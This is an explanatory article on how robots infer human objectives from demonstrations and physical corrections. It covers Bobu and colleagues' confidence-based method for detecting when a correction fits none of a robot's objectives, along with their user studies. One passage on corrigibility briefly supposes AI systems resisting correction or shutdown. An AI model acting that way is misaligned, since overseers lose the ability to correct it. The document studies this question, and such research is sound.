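# Human corrections as evidence that an agent's objective space is wrong

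## What does it mean for an agent's objective space to be wrong?

Objective learning is a branch of robotics and artificial intelligence in which machines infer what people want from what people do, so that a programmer does not have to specify the goal in full. The evidence may be a demonstration of a task, a choice between two options, or a correction, which is an intervention intended to change what the machine is doing. Most methods begin with a fixed set of possible descriptions of what the person wants, called the objective space or hypothesis space, and the machine uses the evidence to choose among them. An objective space is wrong, or misspecified, when it contains no adequate description of what the person wants.

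Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. A robot arm carrying a cup to a table passes closer to a woman than she likes, so she pushes it away from her body. The robot's objectives can include the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from people. Her push also happens to bring the cup nearer the table, so the robot infers that she wants the cup lower and carries it lower for the rest of the movement.

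An agent's objective space can be wrong even when its sensors work. Bobu and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the robot had full information about where the person and the objects were. The robot had access to the woman's position, but none of the objectives it could consider used it.

### Features, weights and candidate objectives

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that an objective can reward or penalise. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, work through an example with three. The first is efficiency, which they compute as the sum of squared velocities along the arm's path. The second is the cup's distance from the table. The third is closeness to a laptop, which counts only inside a fixed radius around the machine. Adding up each feature over a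 whole path ξ gives a short list of totals, Φ(ξ). The robot multiplies each total by a weight, and the weights together form a vector θ. The cost of a path is then

C_θ(ξ) = θᵀΦ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ)

and the robot plans the path with the lowest cost. With θ = (0, 1, 0) it minimises distance from the table and nothing else; with θ = (0, 0, 1) it only avoids the laptop. Every permitted choice of weights is a candidate objective, and the set of all of them, Θ, is the objective space. Since weights can vary continuously, the space holds infinitely many candidates. None of them mentions distance from people.

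A robot can have the wrong objective in two ways. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries a mug so high above a table that the mug would break if it slipped. That robot puts too little weight on a feature it already has, and a better weight would fix the behaviour. In the cup example, the robot lacks the feature it needs, so no choice of weights would fix the behaviour except by coincidence, because of where the woman is sitting.

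Bobu and colleagues (2020) define objective space misspecification as the case where the person's true cost function lies far outside every C_θ. This definition makes misspecification a matter of degree, because a finite list of features can only approximate the preferences a person might have. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) separates the case where a robot's representation leaves out something the person cares about from the case where it captures that thing poorly. For example, a feature that measured distance from the woman's chair would be on the list but would still mislead the robot once she stood up.

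A longer list of features, or features that the robot learns from data, can enrich the objective space, but some human actions will still have motives outside it. Bobu and colleagues regard their work as complementary to such efforts. They argue that even a complex model isn't guaranteed to cover everything, and that refitting the whole space to each new batch of human input risks overfitting to the latest observations.

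### Why ordinary uncertainty does not help

To learn from a push, the robot needs a human model: an assumption about how a person's wishes produce the person's actions. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones:

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / Σ exp(−β C_θ(u′))

Here u is the action the person took and C_θ(u) is the cost of the path that results from it. The sum in the denominator runs over every action u′ the person could have taken (for continuous pushes it is an integral).

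The inverse temperature β sets how closely the person's actions track the cost. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. If two actions differ in cost by 1, the lower-cost action is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the model describes a person who always picks the best action. Doubling every weight in θ while halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues (2020) fix the length of θ at one to make values of β comparable across candidates. For physical corrections, the cost also includes the person's effort, on the assumption that people prefer not to push harder than they must. Designers normally fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's input and use it to measure how well the objective space explains what the person did.

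With β fixed, the robot can apply Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability P(θ) for each candidate and revises it after seeing the action u:

P(θ | u) = P(u | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(u | θ′) P(θ′)

The sum in this denominator runs only over the candidates in Θ. Dividing by it makes the revised probabilities, called the posterior, add up to one whatever the person did.

Suppose the robot has two candidate objectives, "stay near the table" and "move efficiently", and initially gives each a probability of one half. A person then pushes the robot, and the push has probability 0.2 under the first objective and 0.1 under the second. The posterior is two thirds for the first and one third for the second. If the push instead had probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, the posterior would be the same. That push is a thousand times less likely under both objectives, but the factor of a thousand cancels when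 the posterior is normalized.

Further input can make matters worse. If the person gives ten such pushes, independent of each other and each twice as likely under the first candidate, the odds in that candidate's favour reach 1,024 to 1. The robot is then almost certain of an objective under which all ten pushes were very unlikely.

A robot with the wrong list sometimes has a widely spread posterior, but so does a robot that has received no input yet, or only uninformative input, so a wide posterior doesn't by itself show that the list is wrong. Bobu and colleagues (2018) make the general point that methods that track uncertainty over objectives use human input as evidence about *which* hypothesis is correct, without testing whether *any* of them is. The sum in the formula has no term for "none of these", so that possibility starts with probability zero and no observation can raise it.

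### How a correction changes the weights

Robots that share a workspace with people have long been able to yield to a push. Impedance control, the most common scheme, treats the push as a disturbance: the arm gives way somewhat like a spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, and that the push therefore carries information about the objective the robot should have.

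Bajcsy and colleagues turn the push into a comparison between two paths. The first is the planned path, which is the best one under the robot's current weights. The robot gets the second by bending the planned path in the direction of the push. The bend spreads smoothly to neighbouring points, while the two ends stay fixed. They treat this corrected path as an estimate of what the person wanted.

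Keeping a full posterior over continuous weights is too slow for a robot that must respond during the movement, so the robot keeps only a single best estimate. Two quantities decide the new estimate. After an approximation to the denominator of the human model, the log-probability of the corrected path depends on the weights only through −θᵀ(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned), which favours weights that make the corrected path cheaper than the planned one. A Gaussian prior centred on the current estimate subtracts a penalty, the squared distance from that estimate divided by 2α, which discourages large jumps. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the standard update:

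θ′ = θ − α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

The constant α determines how much the robot learns from one push. Bajcsy and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign because their θ describes a reward to maximise, whereas Bobu and colleagues use a minus sign because theirs describes a cost.

Suppose the cup's distance from the table adds up to 10 along the planned path and to 8 along the corrected one, with α at 0.1. The weight on table distance rises by 0.2, so the objective penalizes height more and the robot replans a lower path. This is the right update if the person wanted the cup lower. Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten participants, who had to correct the tilt of a cup, its height above the table, or its route over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced the force they applied and the time they spent pushing, and it brought the robot's behaviour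 closer to what was intended. In each task, though, the robot's objective had just two features, velocity and the one that the participants had to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the relevant features are given, so their results support the update only when the objective space is right.

The same arithmetic applies to the cup example. The woman pushes the arm sideways, the cup drops a little on the way, and the total for table distance falls from 10 to 8. The weight on table distance rises by 0.2, just as it would if she had meant to lower the cup. Her distance from the arm may have doubled, but Φ has no entry for it. The formula also doesn't measure how well any set of weights explains the push, so a push that no set of weights explains changes the weights as much as a sensible push with the same feature difference. The weights stay the same only if the push leaves every feature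 in Φ unchanged.

People rarely correct a feature the robot lacks without also changing the features it has. Bobu and colleagues (2018) recorded 12 people correcting a seven-joint robot arm, then analyzed each correction as if the robot lacked the feature the person was trying to change. The known features still shifted by amounts large enough to matter. In an example from their 2020 paper, a person repeatedly pushes an arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature is distance from the table. The standard update gives that feature a series of fictitious weights, and the arm oscillates along its path.

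These are cases of unintended learning, a change in the learned objective that the person did not mean to cause. The term is older than the work on missing features. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a case in which someone pushes a cup towards the table and accidentally tilts it. Both height and tilt are on the robot's list of features, so the standard update changes both weights. The paper's method is based on the assumption that each push is meant to correct a single feature, and it updates only the weight of the feature that best fits the push. This reduces unintended learning when the intended feature is on the list, but if it is missing, the method still picks a listed feature, and the woman who wanted more room may still get a lower cup.

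### Two larger questions

Human corrections range from a push on a robot arm to more serious interventions, such as an order or a shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies the word to goals that give an agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to those goals. Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about the objective is enough for corrigibility, because an uncertain agent can still resist correction of the procedure it uses to work out what counts as correct behaviour. An incomplete objective space is a mistake in that procedure. The first question is whether an agent that can detect a poor fit between its objectives and people's corrections would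 stay open to correction where a merely uncertain agent would not.

The other question concerns ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts an agent uses to represent the world and those people use to state what they want. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worry more about messy mismatches, in which a system's internal workings don't correspond to any concept people would recognise.

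The robot with the cup has a simpler defect, since it can represent where the woman is but has no objective that refers to her location. A correction that fits none of an agent's objectives might therefore come from a missing feature, a clumsy push, or a deeper difference in concepts. The second question is whether people could use such corrections to detect the deeper difference and tell it apart from the other two.

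## How can a robot tell that a correction fits none of its objectives?

Both questions assume that a robot can measure how well its objectives explain a correction. Bobu and colleagues use the inverse temperature β in the human model as this measure. Their robot estimates β from what the person does, and they call the estimate situational confidence. If the estimate is low under every candidate objective, the person's behaviour looks close to random under all of them.

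Designers still usually fix β in advance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces a method for inferring objectives from demonstrations, notes that most current Bayesian methods of this kind require the designer to set β, and leaves estimating β to future work. In its tests on small grid worlds, setting β slightly too low seemed to do less harm than setting it too high.

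### The precursor: predicting where a pedestrian will walk

Bobu and colleagues adapted the idea from research on collision avoidance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) considered a small quadcopter that must cross a room where a person is walking. The quadcopter predicts her path with the noisily rational model, assuming she is heading for a known goal by the most direct route. The predictions form a narrow band along the straight line to the goal when β is high and spread out in all directions when β is low.

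The narrow prediction fails if the person walks around a coffee spill that the quadcopter has no information about. The traditional reading of β as a measure of rationality implies that she has become less rational, although she has a good reason for her detour. Fisac and colleagues instead interpreted a low β as a sign that the model describes her current motion badly, and renamed β "model confidence".

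Their quadcopter keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. After every step the person takes, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that step and rescales the results to add up to one:

b′(β) = P(u | θ, β) b(β) / Σ P(u | θ, β′) b(β′)

Here u is the step and θ is the person's goal. As a simplified case, suppose β can only be 0.05 or 10, and the person can either step straight towards her goal or take a detour that costs 1 more. The detour has a probability of about 0.00005 at β = 10 and about 0.49 at β = 0.05, so a single detour multiplies the odds in favour of the low value by more than 10,000. A straight step is nearly certain at β = 10 and has a probability of about 0.51 at β = 0.05, so it only about doubles the odds in favour of the high value. It therefore takes about fourteen straight steps to restore confidence after one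 detour. Fisac and colleagues let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so that older steps count for less.

To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations of a quadcopter crossing the same space. They compared estimated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed about equally well. When people walked around the spill, the quadcopter that estimated β kept farther from them than the other two and reached its own goal sooner. In a third setting, people walked to two known goals and then to one that was missing from the quadcopter's list. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

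If the person's goal is also uncertain, the robot can keep a probability for every pair of goal and β. A later paper, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), makes this calculation fast enough for crowded spaces by running it on a graphics processor, which produces predictions 125 times per second and can handle several people at once.

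A quadcopter and a robot arm need β for different purposes. The quadcopter only has to predict where a person might go, so when its confidence falls, it can widen its predictions and keep a greater distance. The robot arm uses a person's input to decide what it should do, so when its confidence falls, the input should have less influence on its objective.

### Inferring β together with the objective

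For the robot arm, Bobu and colleagues define a joint probability b(θ, β) for every pair of objective and confidence level. Bayes' rule revises it after each human input u:

b′(θ, β) = P(u | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(u | θ′, β′) b(θ′, β′)

In the earlier example, β was fixed, and the robot reached the same posterior, two thirds and one third, whether the push had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 under the two objectives or 0.0002 and 0.0001. Now suppose the robot also considers a β close to zero for each objective, at which each of 1,000 possible pushes has a probability of 0.001. Each of the four pairs of objective and β starts with a probability of one quarter.

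After the first push, the two low-β pairs have a combined probability of less than 1%, and the probabilities of the two objectives are still about two thirds and one third. After the second push, the low-β pairs have a combined probability of 87%, and the objectives are at 52% and 48%. The second push hardly changes the robot's view of which objective is right, but it is strong evidence that neither explains what the person did.

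This works because at β = 0 every objective predicts that all actions are equally likely. Low values of β therefore largely serve the purpose of the "none of these" term that the ordinary formula lacks, but they don't indicate what the person wants instead. If the posterior puts all its weight on β = 0, the probabilities of the objectives are the same as before the input.

β can be compared across objectives only because every weight vector θ has length one. Without that restriction, the list could include weights of (0, 1, 0) with β = 10, (0, 10, 0) with β = 1 and (0, 0.1, 0) with β = 100. All three give the same probabilities, so the same behaviour would support both high and low confidence in what is really one objective. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) states the general result that a person's choices identify only the product of the inverse temperature and the scale of the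 reward. With the length fixed, θ describes the relative importance of the features and β captures the overall scale.

Even with a fixed length, β depends on the units in which the designer measures each feature. If the designer measures height in centimetres instead of metres, the costs under a pure height objective grow a hundredfold, and the β that fits the same behaviour falls by the same factor. The β for a pure laptop objective doesn't change. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) uses features whose values lie between 0 and 1, which limits such differences.

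### Demonstrations: a table with 171 cells

In a demonstration, the person guides the arm along a whole path by hand. The robot can analyse the path afterwards, so it has time to calculate the joint posterior for a grid of objectives and values of β. Bobu and colleagues do this for three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

They first let each of the three weights be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 combinations. They drop the one with only zeros and scale the rest to length one, which makes some of them identical. For example, (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both become (0, 1, 0). This leaves 19 different weight vectors. For β they use nine values: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The resulting table has 19 columns and nine rows, and each of its 171 cells starts with the same probability.

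The next step is to calculate how likely the demonstrated path is in each cell. The exact human model would require an integral over every path the arm could have taken. Bobu and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 1,500 sample paths. To produce them, they draw random weight vectors of length one and use a trajectory optimizer, a program that searches for the path with the lowest cost, to find a good path for each. The likelihood of a demonstrated path ξ is then

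P(ξ | θ, β) ≈ exp(−β θᵀΦ(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β θᵀΦ(ξ′))

where the sum runs over the 1,500 sample paths ξ′. The algorithm multiplies each cell by its likelihood and divides by the total, and it repeats this for every further demonstration.

A little calculus shows why a bad fit pushes probability towards the low values of β. Within one column of the table, θ is fixed. If β increases slightly, the logarithm of the likelihood changes at a rate equal to

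(average cost of the sample paths) − (cost of the demonstration)

where the average weights each sample path by its probability at the current β. As long as the demonstration is cheaper than this average, a higher β fits it better. The average itself falls as β rises, because cheap paths gain probability, and the best β is the one at which the two costs are equal. If the demonstration costs more than the plain average of all 1,500 paths, every increase in β makes it less likely, and the lowest value in the column fits best. The clearest case of a misspecified objective space is a demonstration for which this happens in all 19 columns.

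Bobu and colleagues illustrate the table with three demonstrations:

- The first is a computer-generated path that keeps the cup as close to the table as possible. The posterior peaks at the correct weights, (0, 1, 0), and at the highest β.
- The second comes from a person with the same aim. The peak stays at the correct weights but moves to a lower β, and it is less pronounced because the movement is imperfect.
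- The third is a computer-generated path that keeps the cup away from a person's body, which none of the three features measures. The posterior spreads almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors and concentrates on the lowest values of β.

The third path was an optimal solution to the task it was meant to demonstrate, so clumsiness can't account for the low β.

Bobu and colleagues also turn the table into a yes-or-no test. The robot flags the correction if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε. The condition has to hold for every θ because a low β for a single objective shows only that the person wasn't pursuing that objective. They recommend choosing ε using a few simulated paths like the ones above.

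### Corrections: the smallest push with the same effect

A robot has to respond to a correction while it is still moving, and a grid of weights quickly becomes too slow for this as features are added. With three levels per weight, ten features would give 59,049 combinations before removing duplicates, and each would need its own sum over possible pushes. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, without reference to any particular θ, and then update θ.

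The calculation begins with the bent path described earlier. Bajcsy and colleagues compute it as

ξ_corrected = ξ_planned + μA⁻¹U

where U contains the push u at the moment it occurs and zeros at all other times. The matrix A determines how the bend spreads along the path, and the number μ determines its size. Adding up the features along the bent path gives Φ_corrected.

Under the human model, the cost of a push is θᵀΦ_corrected + λ‖u‖². The first part is the cost of the resulting path. The second is the person's effort, the squared size of the push multiplied by a constant λ. Bobu and colleagues now add an assumption: the person first decides what feature values the path should have and then chooses a push that produces them. All pushes that produce the same feature values have the same path cost, so that part cancels out and only effort remains:

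P(u | Φ_corrected, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖u′‖²) du′

The integral covers every push u′ that would have produced the same feature values. A person who has any of the robot's objectives in mind has no reason to push harder than her chosen feature values require, so wasted effort suggests that she was trying to achieve something outside those objectives. The robot can measure this waste without knowing her objective because the weights θ no longer appear.

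To measure it, the robot looks for the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features. This push, u*, is the solution to

minimise ‖u′‖² subject to Φ(ξ_planned + μA⁻¹U′) = Φ_corrected

If the robot's only feature is height and the person pushes straight down, u* equals her push. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, u* is a gentle downward push.

The integral is still too hard to calculate exactly. Bobu and colleagues extend it to all possible pushes and add a large penalty for those that miss the required feature values. They then apply the Laplace approximation, which replaces a peaked function with a bell curve centred on the peak, in this case u*. If pushes have k dimensions, the volume under the bell curve is proportional to β^(−k/2). Dividing by this volume and taking the logarithm gives

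log P(u | Φ_corrected, β) ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

The first term penalises a high β if the push wasted effort, and the second term rewards a high β. To find the best balance, one sets the derivative with respect to β to zero:

−λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k/(2β) = 0

Solving for β gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The difference in the denominator is the wasted effort. It can't be negative, because u* is by definition the smallest push that has the same effect. As the wasted effort approaches zero, β̂ grows without limit. A prior that makes extreme values of β unlikely would keep the estimate finite, and Bobu and colleagues note that a prior is often appropriate.

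People who correct one feature often disturb another by accident, so Bobu and colleagues make the estimate separately for each feature. Computation therefore grows only linearly with the number of features. The estimate uses the strength and direction of a push but not its timing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes that the moment a person decides to intervene is also evidence about the goal.

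### From β̂ to a smaller update

The robot still has to decide how much to learn from a push with a given β̂. For this, Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if some θ in the robot's objective space explains the correction well and 0 if none does. The robot can't observe E, so it uses β̂ as evidence about E.

To interpret this evidence, the robot needs to know which values of β̂ are typical of explained and unexplained corrections. Bobu and colleagues found out by using the recordings described earlier, in which 12 people corrected a robot arm. They had told each person which feature to correct, so they knew the true value of E for any list of features they gave the robot. They calculated β̂ for each case and fitted two chi-squared distributions per feature, one for E = 1 and one for E = 0. A chi-squared distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long tail to the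 right. During a task, the robot combines the fitted curves with an initial probability of one half for each value of E:

P(E = 1 | β̂) = P(β̂ | E = 1) / (P(β̂ | E = 1) + P(β̂ | E = 0))

The change in the features, ΔΦ = Φ_corrected − Φ_planned, provides further evidence. If E = 1, the corrected path should have a low cost under the person's weights, and the approximation behind the standard update gives a likelihood of exp(−θᵀΔΦ). If E = 0, the corrected feature values contain no information about θ, so Bobu and colleagues model them as random scatter around the planned values, with a likelihood of c·exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²). A larger ν makes the scatter narrower, and c makes the distribution integrate to one.

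The robot then looks for the weights with the highest posterior probability, using the same Gaussian prior around its current estimate as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the damped update:

θ′ = θ − α w ΔΦ, where w = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) · exp(−θ′ᵀΔΦ)

Γ₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) · c · exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

This is the standard update multiplied by w, the probability that the correction is explained, given both β̂ and the change in the features. The robot makes the full standard update if w = 1 and leaves its weights unchanged if w = 0. Because w also depends on the new weights θ′, they have no closed-form solution, and the robot has to find them numerically. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) describes the result as learning in proportion to the robot's confidence that it can explain the input. The published code, *beta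 adaptive pHRI*, lets a user switch between this rule, the standard update and the update that changes only one feature at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose λ = 1 and a robot knows only one feature, the height of a cup summed along its path. A push has two components, sideways and down, so k = 2. Only the downward component affects height, so u* is always the downward component alone.

A person who wants the cup lower pushes with a force of 0.5 sideways and 4 down. The squared size of the push is 0.25 + 16 = 16.25, and the squared size of u* is 16. The wasted effort is the difference, 0.25, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4.

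A person who wants the cup farther from her body pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 0.5 down. Her push is as strong as the first, with a squared size of 16.25, but u* now has a squared size of only 0.25. The wasted effort is 16, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 16) = 0.0625, which is 1/64 of the estimate for the first push.

The remaining steps need numbers that would normally come from calibration. The values here are illustrative. Suppose that the fitted curve for explained corrections has a height of 0.18 at β̂ = 4 and the curve for unexplained corrections has a height of 0.02. The first push then has a probability of 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9 of being explained. At β̂ = 0.0625, suppose that the heights are 0.2 and 1.8, which gives the second push a probability of 0.1. (Heights above 1 are possible because these are probability densities.)

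Suppose also that each unit of downward force lowers the height total by 0.1, the weight on height starts at zero, and α = 0.5. Setting ν to π makes the constant c equal to one. The table includes a third push, 4 sideways and 4 down, which lowers the cup as much as the first push and wastes as much effort as the second.

| Push (sideways, down) | β̂ | P(E = 1 given β̂) | Change in height total | w | Standard update | Damped update |
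|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 4 | 4 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.94 | +0.2 | +0.188 |
| 4, 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.025 | +0.0025 |
| 4, 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.16 | +0.2 | +0.031 |

The standard update is the same for the first and third pushes because they change the height by the same amount. The damped update is almost as large as the standard one for the first push and less than a sixth as large for the third. In the first and third rows, w is somewhat higher than the probability based on β̂ alone, because a large change in height is less likely under the random-scatter model.

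The robot never discovers in these cases that the person may care about her distance from the arm. The damped update only limits how much of a sideways push the robot mistakes for a preference about height. β̂ also depends on the absolute amount of wasted effort, so a push in the same direction as the first but eight times as strong would have a β̂ of 0.0625 too.

### Approximations and calibration data

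The joint update of θ and β follows from Bayes' rule, but both practical algorithms depart from it. For demonstrations, the grid limits the objectives to 19, and the algorithm uses the 1,500 sample paths in place of all possible paths. Each sample path is a good solution for some mixture of the robot's three features. Bobu and colleagues describe the sample as a heuristic that works well in practice but has no theoretical justification.

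The method for corrections involves more approximations. The bent path is only a guess at what the person wanted, and Losey and colleagues also treat the idea that a push implies an intended path as an approximation. To make the calculation fast, the method assumes that people choose feature values first and then a push. It uses the Laplace approximation twice, in the formula for β̂ and in the likelihood for E = 1. The robot also keeps only its best estimate of θ, so it has no record of how uncertain it is between objectives.

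The program that searches for u* may return a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess, and an error in u* causes an error in β̂. Bobu and colleagues got reasonable results by starting the search from a push of zero. Ideally the whole cycle would run 60 times per second, but planning a new path takes longer than a sixtieth of a second, so the robot ignores further pushes until it has finished responding to the current one.

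Two constants, λ and ν, must be set before the robot can be used. The value of λ doesn't matter as long as it stays the same during calibration and use, because it rescales every β̂ by the same factor and the fitted curves shift accordingly. The value of ν matters more. If it is very small or very large, the likelihood for E = 0 approaches zero, w approaches one, and the robot learns from every correction. In the worked example, making ν ten times larger would raise w for the third push from 0.16 to about 0.85, which removes most of the damping. Bobu and colleagues recommend adjusting ν on recorded corrections until unexplained ones barely change the weights and explained ones change them properly, but they have no automatic way to do this.

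The recordings must include both explained and unexplained corrections for each feature, with the true value of E known for each correction. Bobu and colleagues produced the unexplained ones by withholding a known feature from the robot. In use, the robot may lack a feature that no designer has thought of. The fitted curves then give the right amount of damping only if corrections of unknown features waste about as much effort as corrections of the features that the designers deliberately left out.

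## Does the method work with real people?

Bobu and colleagues tested their method in three experiments, each with 12 people and a seven-joint JACO robot arm. The clearest result comes from a user study in which people corrected the robot while it moved. When the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, estimating β reduced what it learned by mistake. The evidence that β can separate explained from unexplained input is weaker, because it did so in only some demonstration tasks and Bobu and colleagues don't report how often the robot would misclassify a correction.

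### Demonstrations

Participants practised moving the arm by hand, then guided it as it carried a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above a tabletop. Bobu and colleagues told them what to prioritise and later analysed the paths with the 171-cell table described earlier, in which the robot's only features are efficiency, distance from the tabletop and closeness to the laptop.

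They predicted the same patterns as in their three illustrative demonstrations. If the robot had the feature, they expected a peak at the correct weights and a high β, and if it didn't, they expected low values of β and no favoured weights.

| What participants had to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result for single demonstrations | Result for all 12 together | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
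| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for 10 of 12 | Correct weights, fairly high β | Yes |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β, no favoured weights | Even more probability on the lowest β | Yes |
| The same, from a different position | No | High β for some, low β for others | Low β, laptop weights slightly favoured | Only for some people |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear peak in the example shown | Correct weights, fairly high β | Only with all 12 |

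In the laptop task, two participants brought the cup too close to the laptop. The most probable β was about 100 for one good demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, meaning the robot expected people to be less precise in showing what they wanted. It still became more certain of the correct weights as it saw more demonstrations.

The second body-avoidance task had the same aim as the first, but the person was in a different place. From the new position, some participants chose a route that also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot attributed these demonstrations to the laptop feature and assigned them a high β. Other participants took the shortest route around their body and ignored the laptop, which produced a low β. The combined β was low only because participants chose different routes, and a robot that learns from one person can't rely on that variety.

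The table task failed for a different reason. The robot's feature counts distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there, but most participants lowered it gradually. Bobu and colleagues treat this as noise in the demonstration of a known feature. Another interpretation is that the feature was badly defined, since most participants had a similar idea of staying close to the table and the formula didn't match it. On that reading, low confidence after a single demonstration would be a useful warning.

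### Recorded corrections

The second experiment produced the calibration recordings described earlier. While the arm followed a preset path without learning anything, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 other people to make one correction per run, to the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its tilt. The same push could count as explained with one list of features and unexplained with another, so differences between people are unlikely to have caused the result.

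On average, β̂ was higher for explained corrections. An analysis of variance, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, gave F(1,521) = 9.91 and p = 0.0017. The estimates for unexplained corrections were close to zero. Those for explained corrections varied widely. Bobu and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in how well people performed the correction.

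A difference in averages doesn't show how well β̂ would classify a single push. Judging by the printed figures, whether a correction was explained accounted for only about 2% of the relevant variation in β̂ (9.91 / (9.91 + 521)). This is a rough guide, because β̂ can be extremely large when a push wastes almost no effort, and a few such values can dominate the variation. The share of corrections the robot would classify correctly would be more informative, but Bobu and colleagues don't report it.

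### Corrections while the robot learns

The third experiment tested the damped update. The 12 participants were six women and six men aged 18 to 30, and ten had a technical background. None had used this robot before, so the calibration data came from other people. Each participant used two versions of the robot in random order, without knowing how either worked. One version used the standard update with a fixed β, and the other used the damped update with an estimated β.

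In two of the four tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other two, it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first saw the faulty path and then the path they were supposed to teach. They practised once and then completed two recorded rounds with each version.

Bobu and colleagues used two objective measures. The first, regret, is the difference between the feature totals of the desired path and those of the path the robot took. The second is the total distance the robot's weights travelled during learning, which is large if they swing back and forth.

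When the feature was missing, the robot with the damped update had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights travelled a significantly shorter distance (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither regret (p = 0.9991) nor distance (p = 0.1584) differed significantly between the two versions.

Regret is a more informative measure than the length of the weights' path. The damped update can only shrink changes in the weights, so it tends to shorten the path whether or not it identifies the right corrections. A robot that ignored all corrections would have a path of length zero and would learn nothing wrong in the missing-feature tasks, but the study didn't include one. The case for estimating β is that it limits wrong learning while still letting the robot learn when it has the right feature.

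The second half of that case rests on the known-feature tasks, where Bobu and colleagues predicted that the damped update would be "not inferior" to the standard one. To establish this, they would have needed to set the largest loss they would accept and show that the data ruled out anything worse. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a study with 12 people can miss a moderate loss.

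The p-values may also overstate the evidence. Twelve people each completed two rounds of four tasks with each of two versions of the robot, for a total of 192 rounds. The test of the overall effect on regret, F(1,187) = 7.8, has almost as many degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis treated the rounds as independent. Doing so can make p-values too small if some people benefit more from the damped update than others. The 521 degrees of freedom in the analysis of recorded corrections raise the same concern.

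#### What participants noticed

Participants also rated statements about the robot on a seven-point scale. They reported less unintended learning with the damped update. For example, they said they had to undo earlier corrections less often. The printed result is F(1,7) = 9.15 with p = 0.0046, but an F of 9.15 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to a p of about 0.019. A comparison within 12 people would also normally have 11 degrees of freedom where the paper has 7. The result is significant with either p-value, but it is unclear which figure is wrong.

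Ratings of whether the robot completed the task correctly (p = 0.348) and whether it understood what the person wanted (p = 0.46) didn't differ significantly between the two versions. Bobu and colleagues had predicted that the versions would feel the same in the known-feature tasks and that people would notice less unintended learning in the other tasks. They report only one test per group of statements, though, so the published figures don't show whether the ratings followed this pattern.

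It makes sense that the damped update didn't make the robot seem more capable, since it limits wrong learning but can't add a missing feature. The study didn't test whether the robot would accept being stopped or switched off. Every intervention was a push, and the arm's controller yields to pushes regardless of what the robot learns from them.

#### How favourable were the conditions?

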